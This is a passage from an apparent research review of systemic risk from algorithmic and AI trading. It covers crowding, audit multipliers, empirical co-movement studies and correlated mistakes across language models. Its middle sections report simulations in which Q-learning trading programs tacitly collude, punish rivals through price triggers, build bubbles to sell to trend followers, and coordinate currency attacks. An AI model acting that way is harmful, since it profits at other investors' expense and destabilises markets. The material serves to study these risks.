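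In November, Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility* reported that five large firms accounted for a substantial share of trading, and that the ECB believed a rapid unwinding could raise yields sharply even if the economy had barely changed. The ECB also acknowledged that hedge funds buy a lot of newly issued government debt and make the market more liquid, so driving them out would have drawbacks. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls them "news-sensitive, leveraged investors". These risks don't depend on algorithms, since a human manager who reaches a loss limit has to sell just as a program would. The French case is therefore evidence about crowding and borrowing, whether people or programs made the decisions.

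### Fragility that grows faster than adoption

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply a similar multiplier to the spread of AI among investors. In their model, each investor who uses AI sees an asset's true value plus two kinds of noise, one shared by all AI users and one private. The shared noise has weight ρ, which they estimate at 0.6. If both kinds are equally large, the correlation between two users' errors is ρ², or 0.36. As the number of investors grows, the private noise averages out but the shared noise doesn't, as with the correlation floor.

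The model multiplies losses in extreme events by

1/(1 − *r*), with *r* = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of investors who use AI, λ′ is price impact, and β is the fraction of any gap between price and value that passes into the value itself. If a company is worth 100 and its shares trade at 90, a β of 0.28 means that its value drops to 97.2, perhaps because lenders see the low share price and charge the company more. Programs retrained on the new data then become more pessimistic. If ρβ/λ′ stays at 0.5, the effect of adoption is:

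| Share of investors using AI | *r* | Increase in extreme losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 67% |

When adoption rises fourfold, the added losses rise sixfold. Meng and Chen argue that the true relationship is steeper because λ′ falls as more investors use AI. This step is doubtful because they define λ as price impact but treat its decline as a loss of market depth. Lower price impact means that orders move the price less, which should weaken a sell-off. Without this step, the model still produces the 1/(1 − *r*) curve, but they acknowledge that any model with feedback will do so.

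Amplification also depends on β. If β is zero, shared errors make prices more volatile but there is no amplification. Meng and Chen estimate β from how long gaps between price and value last, and say that this isn't direct causal evidence. A gap could also persist because nobody has enough capital to close it. They get their headline figure, an 18–54% increase in extreme losses, by putting such estimates into the model, not by measuring losses in an actual crash.

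The model also assumes that fund managers risk dismissal if they depart from their peers and then underperform. If this pressure is strong enough, AI adoption can jump suddenly from a low level to a high one. Adoption doesn't return to its old level when the pressure eases, because the model assumes that managers' own judgement deteriorates as they rely on AI. Without this deterioration, the change would be fully reversible. The model also predicts that ordinary volatility can be lower in the high-adoption market even though extreme moves are larger, in which case a calm market would not be evidence of safety.

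### Firms that each pass an audit

Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, proposes auditing a trading program without seeing its code, by comparing its positions with price changes. A program that tends to buy as prices rise and sell as they fall uses up liquidity, while one that does the opposite supplies it. Aldridge shows that, under certain conditions, the covariance between prices and positions equals the program's "regret", its extra cost compared with a benchmark that knows average costs in advance. A firm passes if this number stays below a limit.

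Now suppose *N* identical firms respond in proportion to price changes that partly share a common cause. If ρ is the shared part of their behaviour, Aldridge's result is

total regret = *N* × one firm's regret × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With 100 firms and ρ = 0.3, the term in brackets is 30.7, which is also the ratio of the two variances for 100 traders, 0.307σ² and 0.01σ². Total regret is 3,070 times one firm's regret, compared with 100 times if the firms were independent, so the total can be very large even when every firm is well within its limit.

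There is a gap in the derivation. Aldridge defines total regret as the sum of what each firm loses on its own positions, and that sum is just *N* times one firm's regret, however similar the firms are. The larger result requires each firm's trades to raise the others' costs. Price impact can provide this link. If firm *i* trades an amount *z*ᵢ with average zero and variance *s*², and the price moves by λ for each unit that all firms trade together, their expected total cost is

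λ E[(Σ*z*ᵢ)²] = *N*λ*s*² [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

which has the same form. It still assumes that every new firm adds as much trading as the last. If a fixed amount of capital is divided among more firms, the total cost falls towards the correlation floor instead of growing.

Aldridge puts ρ at 0.27 in normal years and 0.61 in April to June 2020, which gives multipliers of about 28 and 60 for 100 firms. These values measure how closely US shares followed the overall market. They would measure the similarity of trading strategies only if every firm used the same momentum rule, so we can infer little from them about actual firms.

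The result is about costs, which can be large without a crash. But the feedback multiplier shows how firms that look safe separately can be unstable together. Suppose each of 100 firms sells $10 million after a 1% fall, and each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%. An auditor who examines one firm finds that its selling lowers the price by another 0.01%, so *k* is 0.01 and the fall barely grows. All 100 firms together sell $1 billion, so *k* is 1 and the price keeps falling until other buyers arrive. If 50 of the firms bought $10 million instead of selling it, *k* would be zero, but audits of the 50 sellers would give the same results.

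## How similar algorithmic traders' behaviour is in practice

The danger from crowding depends on how alike traders are, but firms keep their strategies secret, so researchers have to infer similarity from orders, prices and losses. Any of their measures can be high either because traders are making the same mistake or because they have all understood the same news correctly.

| Measure | What researchers check | Harmless reason for a high figure |
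|---|---|---|
| Correlated order flow | Whether firms buy or sell the same asset at the same time | They all read the news correctly |
| Co-movement of returns | How much of a share's price change the market's change explains | Prices react sooner to news about the economy |
| Co-movement of liquidity | Whether shares become hard to trade at the same time | Market makers watch related prices more closely |
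| Joint tail losses | Whether extreme losses in one share and in the market coincide | Bad news affects many companies |

### What a high correlation can mean

Suppose each program estimates how much a share's value has changed and trades in proportion to its estimate. The estimate is the true change, plus an error that all the programs share, plus an error of the program's own. If these parts are independent and have variances *N*, *U* and *E*, then

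correlation of trades = (*N* + *U*) / (*N* + *U* + *E*)

correlation of errors = *U* / (*U* + *E*)

Researchers can observe trades, but the correlation floor depends on errors.

| News (*N*) | Shared error (*U*) | Own error (*E*) | Correlation of trades | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Trades are equally correlated in these three markets. Mistakes average out as more programs join the top market, but in the bottom one three quarters of the error variance remains however many programs join.

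One way to tell shared information from a shared mistake is to check whether the price change lasts. In the earlier headline example, the price stays near 102 if the news is true and falls back to 100 if it is false. The test is imperfect because a price also falls back after a fund buys in a hurry just to invest new deposits. The result also depends on how long the researcher waits, since a shared mistake that takes a week to correct looks like information if the researcher checks after five minutes.

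### Currency programs that avoided trading with each other

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) studied the currency platform EBS from 2003, when it first admitted trading programs, to 2007. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer had posted each price and whether a person or a computer had traded on it. By the end of 2007, computers were involved in nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

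Their measure of similarity relies on the fact that two programs that both want to buy euros can't trade with each other. If programs think alike, they should trade with one another less than chance would predict. Suppose computers post 30% of the prices that get traded and also take 30%:

| Who posted the price | Who traded on it | Share of volume if matching is random | Share if programs are alike |
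|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 49% | 45% |
| Computer | Human | 21% | 25% |
| Human | Computer | 21% | 25% |
| Computer | Computer | 9% | 5% |

The measure, *R*, is the ratio of human-posted to computer-posted volume in trades that computers initiated, divided by the same ratio in trades that humans initiated. With random matching, *R* is (21/9)/(49/21) = 1. In the last column, it is (25/5)/(45/25), or about 2.8.

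In all three currency pairs, *R* was above 1 on more than 95% of days. Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the programs were alike. Similar behaviour among the humans could produce the same figure, because when computers trade less with each other, humans must also trade less with each other. They favour similarity among the programs as the explanation because market participants told them that early programs used only a few strategies. A prominent one was the three-currency arbitrage described earlier. *R* was highest in euro-yen, which is consistent with many programs there exploiting the same arbitrage gaps, but there are no data on which strategies they used.

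This similarity seems to have helped price discovery. In 2003 and 2004, a trader could have made at least one basis point from a gap between the three exchange rates about 0.5% of the time, but by 2007 this had fallen to 0.03%. Chaboud and colleagues estimated that a typical rise in *R* removed 1.5 seconds of arbitrage opportunities from each minute, compared with 0.2 seconds for a typical rise in the programs' share of trading. The 1.5-second estimate is suspiciously large, since a minute usually contained only one or two such seconds. To separate cause from effect, they used differences in how variable trading was between the two halves of the sample. But *R* can be calculated only when all four kinds of trade occur, which happened in about 5% of minutes in the first half and 64% in the second.

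They also checked whether five-second price changes helped predict the next ones, which would be a sign of pricing errors. More trading by programs made prices less predictable in this way, but *R* had no significant effect. So similarity was useful when programs were closing an obvious gap, but otherwise made no measurable difference.

The evidence on volatility comes from an earlier Federal Reserve version of *Rise of the Machines*, which covers 2006 and 2007. Programs might trade more because a day is volatile, so the paper estimates their effect on volatility using the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which takes months to change. It finds no clear rise in volatility. The estimates point to a small fall, but most are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For euro-dollar trading, the estimated effect of a typical monthly increase in the programs' share is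 a fall in annual volatility from 6.82% to 6.72%. This test concerns the amount of algorithmic trading, not how similarly the traders behaved.

The same version describes a day when similarity probably did harm. On 16 August 2007, a week after the quantitative share funds' losses, the yen jumped twice against the dollar while programs as a group were aggressively selling dollars for yen. Humans initiated more trades than programs, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. Later that day humans bought dollars, and part of the yen's rise reversed. Many observers blamed hedge funds and banks that had borrowed yen cheaply to invest elsewhere and were rushing to repay. People can cause such a rush without programs. In October 1998, before EBS allowed algorithmic trading, the yen rose by about 7% in a day. The abstract of the published version (2014) says that correlated strategies did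 not appear to make the market work worse, "at least not on average".

### Ten fast firms and ten banks in London

Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2016), in *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, applied the reversal test to regulatory records of trades in 92 large UK shares on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012. The records name the firm behind each trade, so the researchers could compare ten high-frequency firms with the ten largest investment banks.

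The fast firms followed one another closely. When some of them bought aggressively, others tended to do the same within the next few trades, and their holdings tended to rise and fall together. The banks showed little of this. When one bank's holdings rose, another's tended to fall, so the banks were absorbing each other's trades.

For each share and minute, the researchers then counted the firms that were mainly aggressive buyers, *B*, and those that were mainly aggressive sellers, *S*. Their measure of one-sidedness is

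*C* = *B* − (*B* + *S*)/2 = (*B* − *S*)/2

If seven firms buy and one sells, *C* is 3. If all ten buy, it is 5. The study related each minute's price change to *C* in that minute and the previous five, holding constant the size of the firms' net purchases. This shows whether the number of firms buying affects the price, separately from how much they buy.

When *C* for the fast firms rose by 1, the price rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the same minute. Over the next five minutes it did not fall back, and may have risen very slightly further. When the banks traded in the same direction, the price moved more at first but then partly reversed. Results for five-minute intervals were similar. Benos and colleagues conclude that the fast firms traded in the same direction because they had the same correct information.

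This is good evidence that similar programs don't routinely push prices away from value. It is weaker evidence about stability, because it covers four months without a market-wide crash and follows prices for only a few minutes. Similarity can also cause problems when the firms have read the news correctly. Benos and colleagues point out that an investor with a large order may find that either all the fast firms will take the other side or none will. A pension fund that has to sell when none will gets a bad price.

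The paper also cites two studies of market makers. Boehmer, Li and Saar found that share prices were less volatile when high-frequency firms' strategies were more alike, probably because the firms were competing to offer the best quotes. Anand and Venkataraman found that market makers in Toronto acted more alike when volatility was low, which somewhat eases the concern that they would all withdraw at once. But *High frequency trading and co-movement in financial markets* (Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putniņš, 2018) cites the same Toronto study as evidence that market makers scale back together when conditions turn bad. Both readings can be true, because market makers that act alike mostly on calm days can still all withdraw on a bad one.

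### Shares that rise and fall together

Malceniece and colleagues looked for similarity across shares instead of across firms. They studied 1,311 shares in 12 European markets as Chi-X, a very fast trading platform that attracted high-frequency firms, arrived between 2007 and 2009. Chi-X added different shares at different times, so the researchers could compare shares it had added with shares it had not, and separate its effect from that of the financial crisis. They measured high-frequency trading as the New York autoquote study did, by the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume.

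They measured co-movement by *R*², the fraction of a share's daily price changes that the market's changes explain. This is unrelated to the currency study's *R*. They calculated a similar figure for liquidity.

| | Average *R*² | Increase from one standard deviation more high-frequency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 41% | 7 percentage points |
| Liquidity | 23% | 10 percentage points |

The rise in *R*² for returns from 41% to 48% would matter to investors. If all shares have the same volatility and move together only because of the market, the volatility of a large, diversified portfolio is proportional to the square root of *R*². The rise would then make the portfolio about 8% more volatile, even if no single share had become riskier. However, the arrival of Chi-X also cut bid-ask spreads by nearly half. The extra co-movement was concentrated in medium-sized and smaller shares, and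 there was no significant effect on the most heavily traded third.

Gerig's *High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets* (2012) found, using Nasdaq data, that fast trading makes the prices of related securities move together. In the US tick-size trial, shares followed the market less closely when wider ticks reduced algorithmic trading.

Some of this co-movement comes from better price discovery. If a small company's shares used to react to economic news a day late, they will follow the market more closely once they react immediately. Malceniece and colleagues measured this delay by comparing how much of a share's daily movement is explained by the market's return that day with how much is explained when the market's returns on the previous four days are included. If the first figure is 30% and the second is 40%, a quarter of the explained movement comes late.

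They attribute 35% of the extra co-movement in returns to shorter delays and 9% to better liquidity, which attracts large institutions that trade many shares at once. They attribute the remaining 56% mostly to high-frequency firms using similar strategies.

That 56% is what was left after the researchers accounted for the other two causes, so it includes anything they didn't measure, such as the effect of programs that correctly apply news about one bank to all banks. The percentages also changed somewhat when the researchers used different control variables. It is also unclear how firms that hold shares for minutes could move prices from one day to the next, since by the evening they have sold most of what they bought in the morning. In the London data, the fast firms' holdings of a share changed over the day by an average of only 16% of the amount they traded.

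The liquidity result is more worrying for stability. A fund that needs cash can usually sell whichever of its shares is easiest to trade, but not if they all become hard to trade at the same time. About a fifth of the extra co-movement in liquidity came through higher volatility, which is consistent with market makers withdrawing from many shares at once. This part was larger in 2008 and 2009. High-frequency trading still improved liquidity in those years, but by less than before the crisis.

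### Extreme losses in Tokyo and China

Measures of joint tail losses exclude ordinary days. A common one is CoVaR, or conditional value at risk. Suppose the market loses more than 2% on one day in twenty overall, but more than 5% on one in twenty of the days when a particular bank's shares are doing extremely badly. The bank's contribution to the market's tail risk is then 3 percentage points. The word "contribution" can mislead, because the bank need not have caused the market's losses. After the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, for example, most Tokyo shares fell together because the news was bad for most companies.

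Jain, Jain and McInish (2016), in *Does high-frequency trading increase systemic risk?*, used correlations and CoVaR to study Arrowhead, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's new trading system. Arrowhead started in January 2010 and cut the delay in handling orders from six seconds to two milliseconds, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016). High-frequency activity rose from zero to 36% of trading volume. The researchers warn that fast, correlated quoting may lead to flash crashes in extreme conditions, and want circuit breakers to take correlations and CoVaR into account.

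Tokyo is a less clean test than Chi-X because the whole exchange switched at once, leaving no slower Tokyo shares for comparison. *Characterization of high speed trading* (2021), a paper published by Japan's Financial Services Agency, notes that the exchange also introduced co-location that month. The Tokyo study therefore supports monitoring joint losses more strongly than it supports a particular estimate of how much fast trading adds to them.

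Cong, Qu and Wu studied mainland Chinese shares from 2015 to 2023, identifying quantitative trading from patterns in order records, such as frequent cancellations (summarised in NTU's *Quantitative Trading*, 2026). When the whole market fell sharply, shares with more quantitative trading were less likely to suffer extreme losses. However, an extreme loss in one of these shares was more likely to spread to the market. The researchers attribute the first result to quantitative traders supplying liquidity, and the second to their using similar signals and risk rules.

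During rapid price falls, the stabilising effect weakened and the harmful one grew. Losses also spread more from shares that attracted speculation and that few mutual funds owned. When the authorities required better reporting of quantitative trading and monitored it more closely, losses spread less in both directions. This suggests that trading behaviour was part of the cause, since reporting rules don't change the news about companies. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

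### Which findings conflict

The London and Chi-X studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether similar trading reflects good information. The London measure rises when ten firms buy the same share in the same minute, even if no other share moves. Co-movement, which the Chi-X study measured, can rise when a single firm buys shares in a hundred companies at once, though this doesn't affect the London measure. The lasting price changes in London could also be part of the unexplained 56% in the Chi-X study. Researchers could check this by testing whether the extra co-movement reverses over the following days.

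The studies disagree about volatility. The currency study found no increase, Chi-X was associated with a slight increase, and the study of 42 share markets found a clearer one. The currency result is the weakest of the three because it effectively rests on 24 monthly readings of how many trading floors had the equipment. That result may also reflect a difference between markets, since arbitrage was reportedly one of the main strategies of the early currency programs.

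The Chinese results look like the reverse of those from Nasdaq, where fast firms absorbed selling when one share crashed but added to it when many did. Part of the difference is that the Chinese study compares shares with each other in a falling market. Those with more quantitative trading did better than the rest, but that could happen even if the same traders' sales were making the whole market fall further. The traders also differ, because investors in mainland China generally can't sell a share on the day they buy it, which rules out much of what a Nasdaq high-frequency firm does.

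None of these studies measures the correlation of errors, so they can't confirm the values of 0.3 or 0.6 that models of crowding use. The average results suggest it was low among fast firms on ordinary days, when most of what they shared was information. These averages are much weaker evidence about crises, because the full currency sample covers 1,067 days and a single day like 16 August 2007 hardly affects them. To estimate the correlation in crises, when it matters most, researchers would need each firm's trades from many such days and would have to check which of the resulting price moves lasted.

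## How trading programs can learn to coordinate without communicating

Trading programs can coordinate even if their owners never share a strategy. In simulated markets, programs that learn by trial and error have come to compete less with one another, build price bubbles together and attack a currency at the same time, without exchanging messages or being programmed to cooperate. This research relies on simulations and theoretical models because public data don't show which traders use learning programs.

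### How Q-learning works

Most of these studies use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can encounter, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q*, of the total profit from taking that action in that state, including later profits. After each round the program updates one cell:

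new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + α × [π + ρ × max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)]

Here *s* is the state, *x* is the action and π is the profit the program has just made. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for the next state, *s*′. The parameter α is the weight on the newest experience, and ρ is the value of a dollar next round relative to a dollar now.

Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 100, the value of a steady profit of 5 per round. The program makes 9 this round, and the best estimate in the next state is also 100. Together these give a value of 9 + 0.95 × 100 = 104, so the estimate rises to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 104 = 100.04.

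The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to find out whether another action is better. These random choices are frequent at first and gradually die out. The rule does not refer to other traders, who affect the program only through prices and profits.

### A market with two informed programs

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning programs into a standard model of trading. In each round, two programs trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and both have exact information about what it will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore the news and buy more as the price falls further below the asset's long-run average. A market maker sees only the total orders from the programs and noise traders,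 and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing. Each program keeps a record of the previous round's price and asset value.

Informed traders make more money if they all hold back, because each one's purchases raise the price for the others. Suppose the asset's long-run average value is 100, it is worth 112 this round, and each unit bought raises the price by 1.

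| Behaviour of the two traders | Units each buys | Price | Gap between price and value | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4 | 108 | 4 | 16 |
| They partly hold back | 3.5 | 107 | 5 | 17.5 |
| They act as a cartel | 3 | 106 | 6 | 18 |
| One breaks from the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | 107.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

Competing traders already limit their orders to avoid pushing up their own costs, but they ignore the cost to the other trader. Traders in a cartel consider both traders' costs. This arrangement is hard to sustain because either trader can gain by buying more.

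### Little noise: punishing aggressive trading

When there was little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the programs made about 10% more than competing traders would have. In the example above, a perfect cartel would make only 12.5% more, so the programs captured about three quarters of the possible gain, as in the second row.

The programs sustained these profits with a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously if the previous price had moved only moderately given the asset's value, and aggressively if it had moved too far. A program that bought too much could therefore gain in one round but would face tougher competition in the next.

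Dou and colleagues explain how this can develop without any reasoning about punishment:

1. At first the programs trade mostly at random, and aggressive orders do well against random opponents.
2. As random choices become rarer, all the programs trade aggressively and their profits fall, so they lower their estimates for aggressive orders.
3. Eventually, cautious orders have higher estimates in states that follow a moderate price move.
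4. Cautious trading leads to another moderate price move, so the programs return to the same kind of state and keep making good profits there.
5. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate, and this works as the punishment.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding unexpected noise orders after the programs had finished learning. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on the next round. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively, by similar amounts, which is what a trigger would produce. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs were using past prices to sustain the collusion.

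### Much noise: a shared learning mistake

When there is a lot of noise trading, the previous price reveals little about what the other program did, so the price-trigger strategy fails. The programs still made more than they would have by competing, because they had all learned to trade too cautiously.

Suppose an aggressive order is really worth 101 and a cautious one 100. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the program, they raise its costs, and a run of such rounds might push its estimate for the aggressive order down to 99. The program then switches to cautious orders. Once it has stopped making random choices, it places no more aggressive orders, so the estimate stays at 99. A lucky run might instead push the estimate up to 103, but the program would then keep placing aggressive orders, and their results would bring the estimate back towards 101. The programs therefore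 correct estimates that are too high but not ones that are too low. This affects aggressive orders more because noise has a bigger effect on the profit from a large order.

When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a round, it made more money and the other made less. The other program didn't react in the next round, so the programs weren't punishing each other. Dou and colleagues attribute this kind of collusion to "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger kind to "artificial intelligence".

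More training doesn't necessarily remove the mistake. With α fixed at 0.01, an estimate has about as much random error as an average of the last 200 results, even after millions of rounds. A smaller α makes the estimates more accurate but slows learning. Dou and colleagues reported in a March 2025 version of the paper that collusive profits rose with α in noisy markets.

The learning mistake may matter more in practice than the price-trigger strategy. The model's parameters imply that price triggers dominated only when a typical noise order was less than about 2% of the size of a program's order, and most real markets probably have much more uninformed trading than that. The price-trigger strategy also failed when there were few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then focused on inferring the asset's value from orders. The programs had to trade cautiously to protect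 their information, and prices became too noisy to reveal what rivals were doing.

### The effect on prices and liquidity

Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and prices less informative. In the example, the price reflects two thirds of the change in value under full competition, but only half under a full cartel. Faster arbitrage might be worth some extra crash risk because it makes prices more accurate, but collusion has no such benefit.

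The model gives the programs their information for free, so it leaves out one possible benefit of coordination. If the programs had to pay for research, higher trading profits would make more research worthwhile. But a 10% increase in profit would pay for only a little more research, and the programs would still use the results less fully than if they competed.

The programs' profits came from other investors. With little noise, each program made about 54 per round in the model's units, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. With a lot of noise, each program again made about 54, while those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases.

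As the number of programs rose from two to nine, collusion generally weakened and prices became more accurate. Collusive profits were highest when noise was low or high, and lowest in between. Limiting the programs' memory could prevent price-trigger collusion, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs might make the learning mistake more often.

### Building a bubble together

The programs in the first paper react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), by the same three economists, describes programs that also plan by predicting how today's trades will affect later prices. These programs learned to create bubbles and sell into them.

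Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 102. Competing traders would stop buying near 102, but the planning programs keep buying. Trend followers join in because the price is rising, and it reaches 108. The programs then sell to the trend followers as the price falls back to 102. If the programs bought at an average of 102 and sold at an average of 106, they make 4 a share, and the trend followers hold shares they overpaid for. The programs can do the reverse after bad news by pushing the price too low and then buying.

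Building a bubble and selling together is harder to coordinate than trading cautiously. At 108, each program does best by selling before the others, so a plan to sell together can collapse just when the bubble is largest. Punishing a program that didn't help build a bubble is also hard if no large bubble forms. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems with more complicated price-trigger rules.

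The model has only a few informed speculators, and the arbitrageurs who could trade against a bubble can trade only limited amounts. The programs settled on the destabilising strategy when trend following was strong. If it were weak, they would have few buyers to sell to. If arbitrageurs had plenty of capital, they could sell at 104 and stop the price from reaching 108.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for an ECB conference, reports that the simpler reactive programs didn't produce this pattern. If that holds more generally, programs could make markets less stable as they get better at predicting prices. The bubble makes prices less accurate as it grows and can end in a crash-like fall.

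### Self-fulfilling crises

Coordination is more dangerous when an action is profitable only if enough traders take it. For example, if enough traders bet against a currency that a central bank is defending, the bank may give up and the traders profit, but a trader who bets against it alone loses money. Such a crisis is self-fulfilling because each trader bets against the currency expecting others to do the same.

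In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had Q-learning programs play a game of this kind. In theory, when everyone knows what a successful attack would pay, either all players attack, causing a crisis, or none do. In a laboratory experiment by Kim and Palfrey, people ended up in the crisis outcome only 12% of the time. Yang's programs could settle on the crisis outcome even without any information about the economy.

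A simple example suggests one reason. Suppose an attack costs each of two programs 4 and pays each of them 10, but only if both attack. While the programs are still choosing at random, each one's rival attacks half the time, so attacking earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. Staying out earns nothing, so both learn to attack. If the cost were 6, attacking would lose an average of 1 and both would learn to stay out, even though a joint attack would still be profitable. The outcome can therefore depend on how the programs were trained as well as on the state of the economy.

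Yang then gave each program its own imperfect signal of how much a successful attack would pay. In theory, traders should attack when the signal passes a threshold. When signals were poor, the programs' threshold was higher than the theory predicts, so they missed some profitable attacks. But they attacked more often than people had in laboratory experiments, where poor information made people very cautious. When signals were accurate, the programs could attack too readily and lose money on average.

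More accurate private signals raised the programs' threshold, so Yang suggests that better information could make crises caused by AI less likely. Public signals could make attacks rarer, especially when the economy was hard to judge, but the programs' thresholds varied more from one simulation to the next. The programs also sometimes coordinated on news that had nothing to do with the economy.

The comparison with people has limits. Participants in laboratory experiments start with some understanding of the game and play relatively few rounds, while the programs start with none and train for a long time. Professional currency traders might also behave differently from these participants.

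Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, used a theoretical model instead of a simulation. They found that AI makes crises faster and more severe by worsening three existing weaknesses of the financial system: borrowing, shortages of liquidity, and the difficulty of seeing what others are doing. AI systems worsen these weaknesses because they process information well, use the same data, act quickly, and respond to situations where an action benefits them more when others take it too.

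Suppose ten funds each conclude that the other nine are about to sell. Each does best by selling first, even if it thinks the asset is worth holding. Human managers might take days to reach that conclusion, which would give a central bank time to lend or reassure investors, but programs might take minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann count better information processing among the dangers, whereas Yang found that more accurate private signals reduced attacks. Both can be true, because a program that is better at judging the economy may also be better at predicting when other traders will sell.

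### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement and implies wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent, and they define collusion by its results instead. Traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by breaking away at the others' expense.

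Brown's objection is convincing for the noisy market, where the programs make the same mistake and don't respond to each other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some economists wouldn't call this collusion. The objection is weaker for the price-trigger strategy, in which programs forgo short-term profit and trade aggressively after signs that a rival hasn't done the same. The programs held back more than traders do in the competitive benchmark, which already accounts for large traders normally holding back to avoid moving the price.

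Whether the programs' behaviour is called collusion matters in law, because authorities usually look for communication or intent before they treat cooperation as illegal. Other investors face the same prices whatever the behaviour is called.

### Whether real firms would behave this way

Real markets differ from the simulations in ways that could prevent collusion. The simulated programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second of trading, even 20 million would take more than three years, and real markets would change in that time. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But a firm that trains its program privately can't train it against its rivals' programs, so a strategy that worked in simulation might fail in the real market.

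The programs also received each asset's true value after every round, so they could detect when the price had moved too far. This is realistic for an option about to expire, but traders never learn the true value of a company's share this way.

In the March 2025 version, all the simulated speculators also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers described as helpful for collusion but not essential. In the noisy market, a firm with a better algorithm could trade more aggressively and make more money, and its rivals wouldn't retaliate. Dou and colleagues argue that firms would avoid this because rivals would then improve their own algorithms, lowering everyone's profits. This isn't very convincing, since each firm would still gain by upgrading first. High-frequency firms have spent heavily on speed under similar conditions.

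Goldstein argues that simulations are better than the alternatives. Interactions among learning programs are too complicated for standard theory, and researchers don't have data showing which traders use which algorithms. Simulations are also easy to repeat, and being in a laboratory doesn't change a program's behaviour as it might a person's. Goldstein concludes that the results are quite credible for real markets. But this argument shows only that the same program would behave the same way in the same conditions, not that real programs or markets are similar enough to the simulated ones.

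Dou and colleagues are more cautious and describe their study as a proof of concept. They note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the technology is already in use. However, the FMSB review found no fully autonomous trading systems. A more direct test would compare markets before and after several firms adopted learning programs, and check whether those firms traded less on their information and whether aggressive trades led to retaliation. This would require records of which algorithm placed each order.

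## What happens when many traders use the same language models

Q-learning programs start untrained and need millions of rounds of trading before they coordinate, whereas language models are already trained when traders begin using them. A few companies supply most of these models, so traders who have never met could make similar decisions from the first day. Large trading firms say they don't let language models decide trades, but small investors face fewer restrictions. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). Nearly all the evidence on how similar such agents' mistakes are, and how much harm they could do, comes from simulations.

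### Whether better models are more alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. These differed in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every situation five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then split each order into two parts:

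order = λ × (value − price) + remainder

A model's order has two parts: a response to the gap between a share's value and its price, and a remainder. The response pushes the price towards value, and λ measures how strong it is. Suppose a share is worth 120 and trades at 100. A model with a λ of 1.2 would normally buy 24 shares, so if it buys 30, the remainder is 6. In a large market, unrelated remainders cancel out, but correlated ones do not fully cancel, and the amount left over is called the correlation floor.

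The remainders were more similar in pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between two models' answers. It made no significant difference whether the same company had made both models. Averaging the remainders of an unlimited number of such models would still leave a variance of 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, within the range assumed in models of crowding.

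However, the remainder includes every reaction to trends, volatility and analysts' views, and some of these reactions may be sensible rather than mistaken. If all good models buy less when volatility is high, their remainders will be correlated even though none of the models is wrong. The remainder of a weak model that answers erratically won't correlate with anything. So the panel shows that better models behave more alike, but not how much of the similarity is shared error.

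The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them form 21 pairs, of which only three are from the same company, too few to show that the provider doesn't matter. Ross and colleagues also cite Kim and co-authors, who studied more than 350 models, found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers and attributed it to shared architectures. The link with capability has more support, since Goel and co-authors also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

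### One simulated market with true and false news

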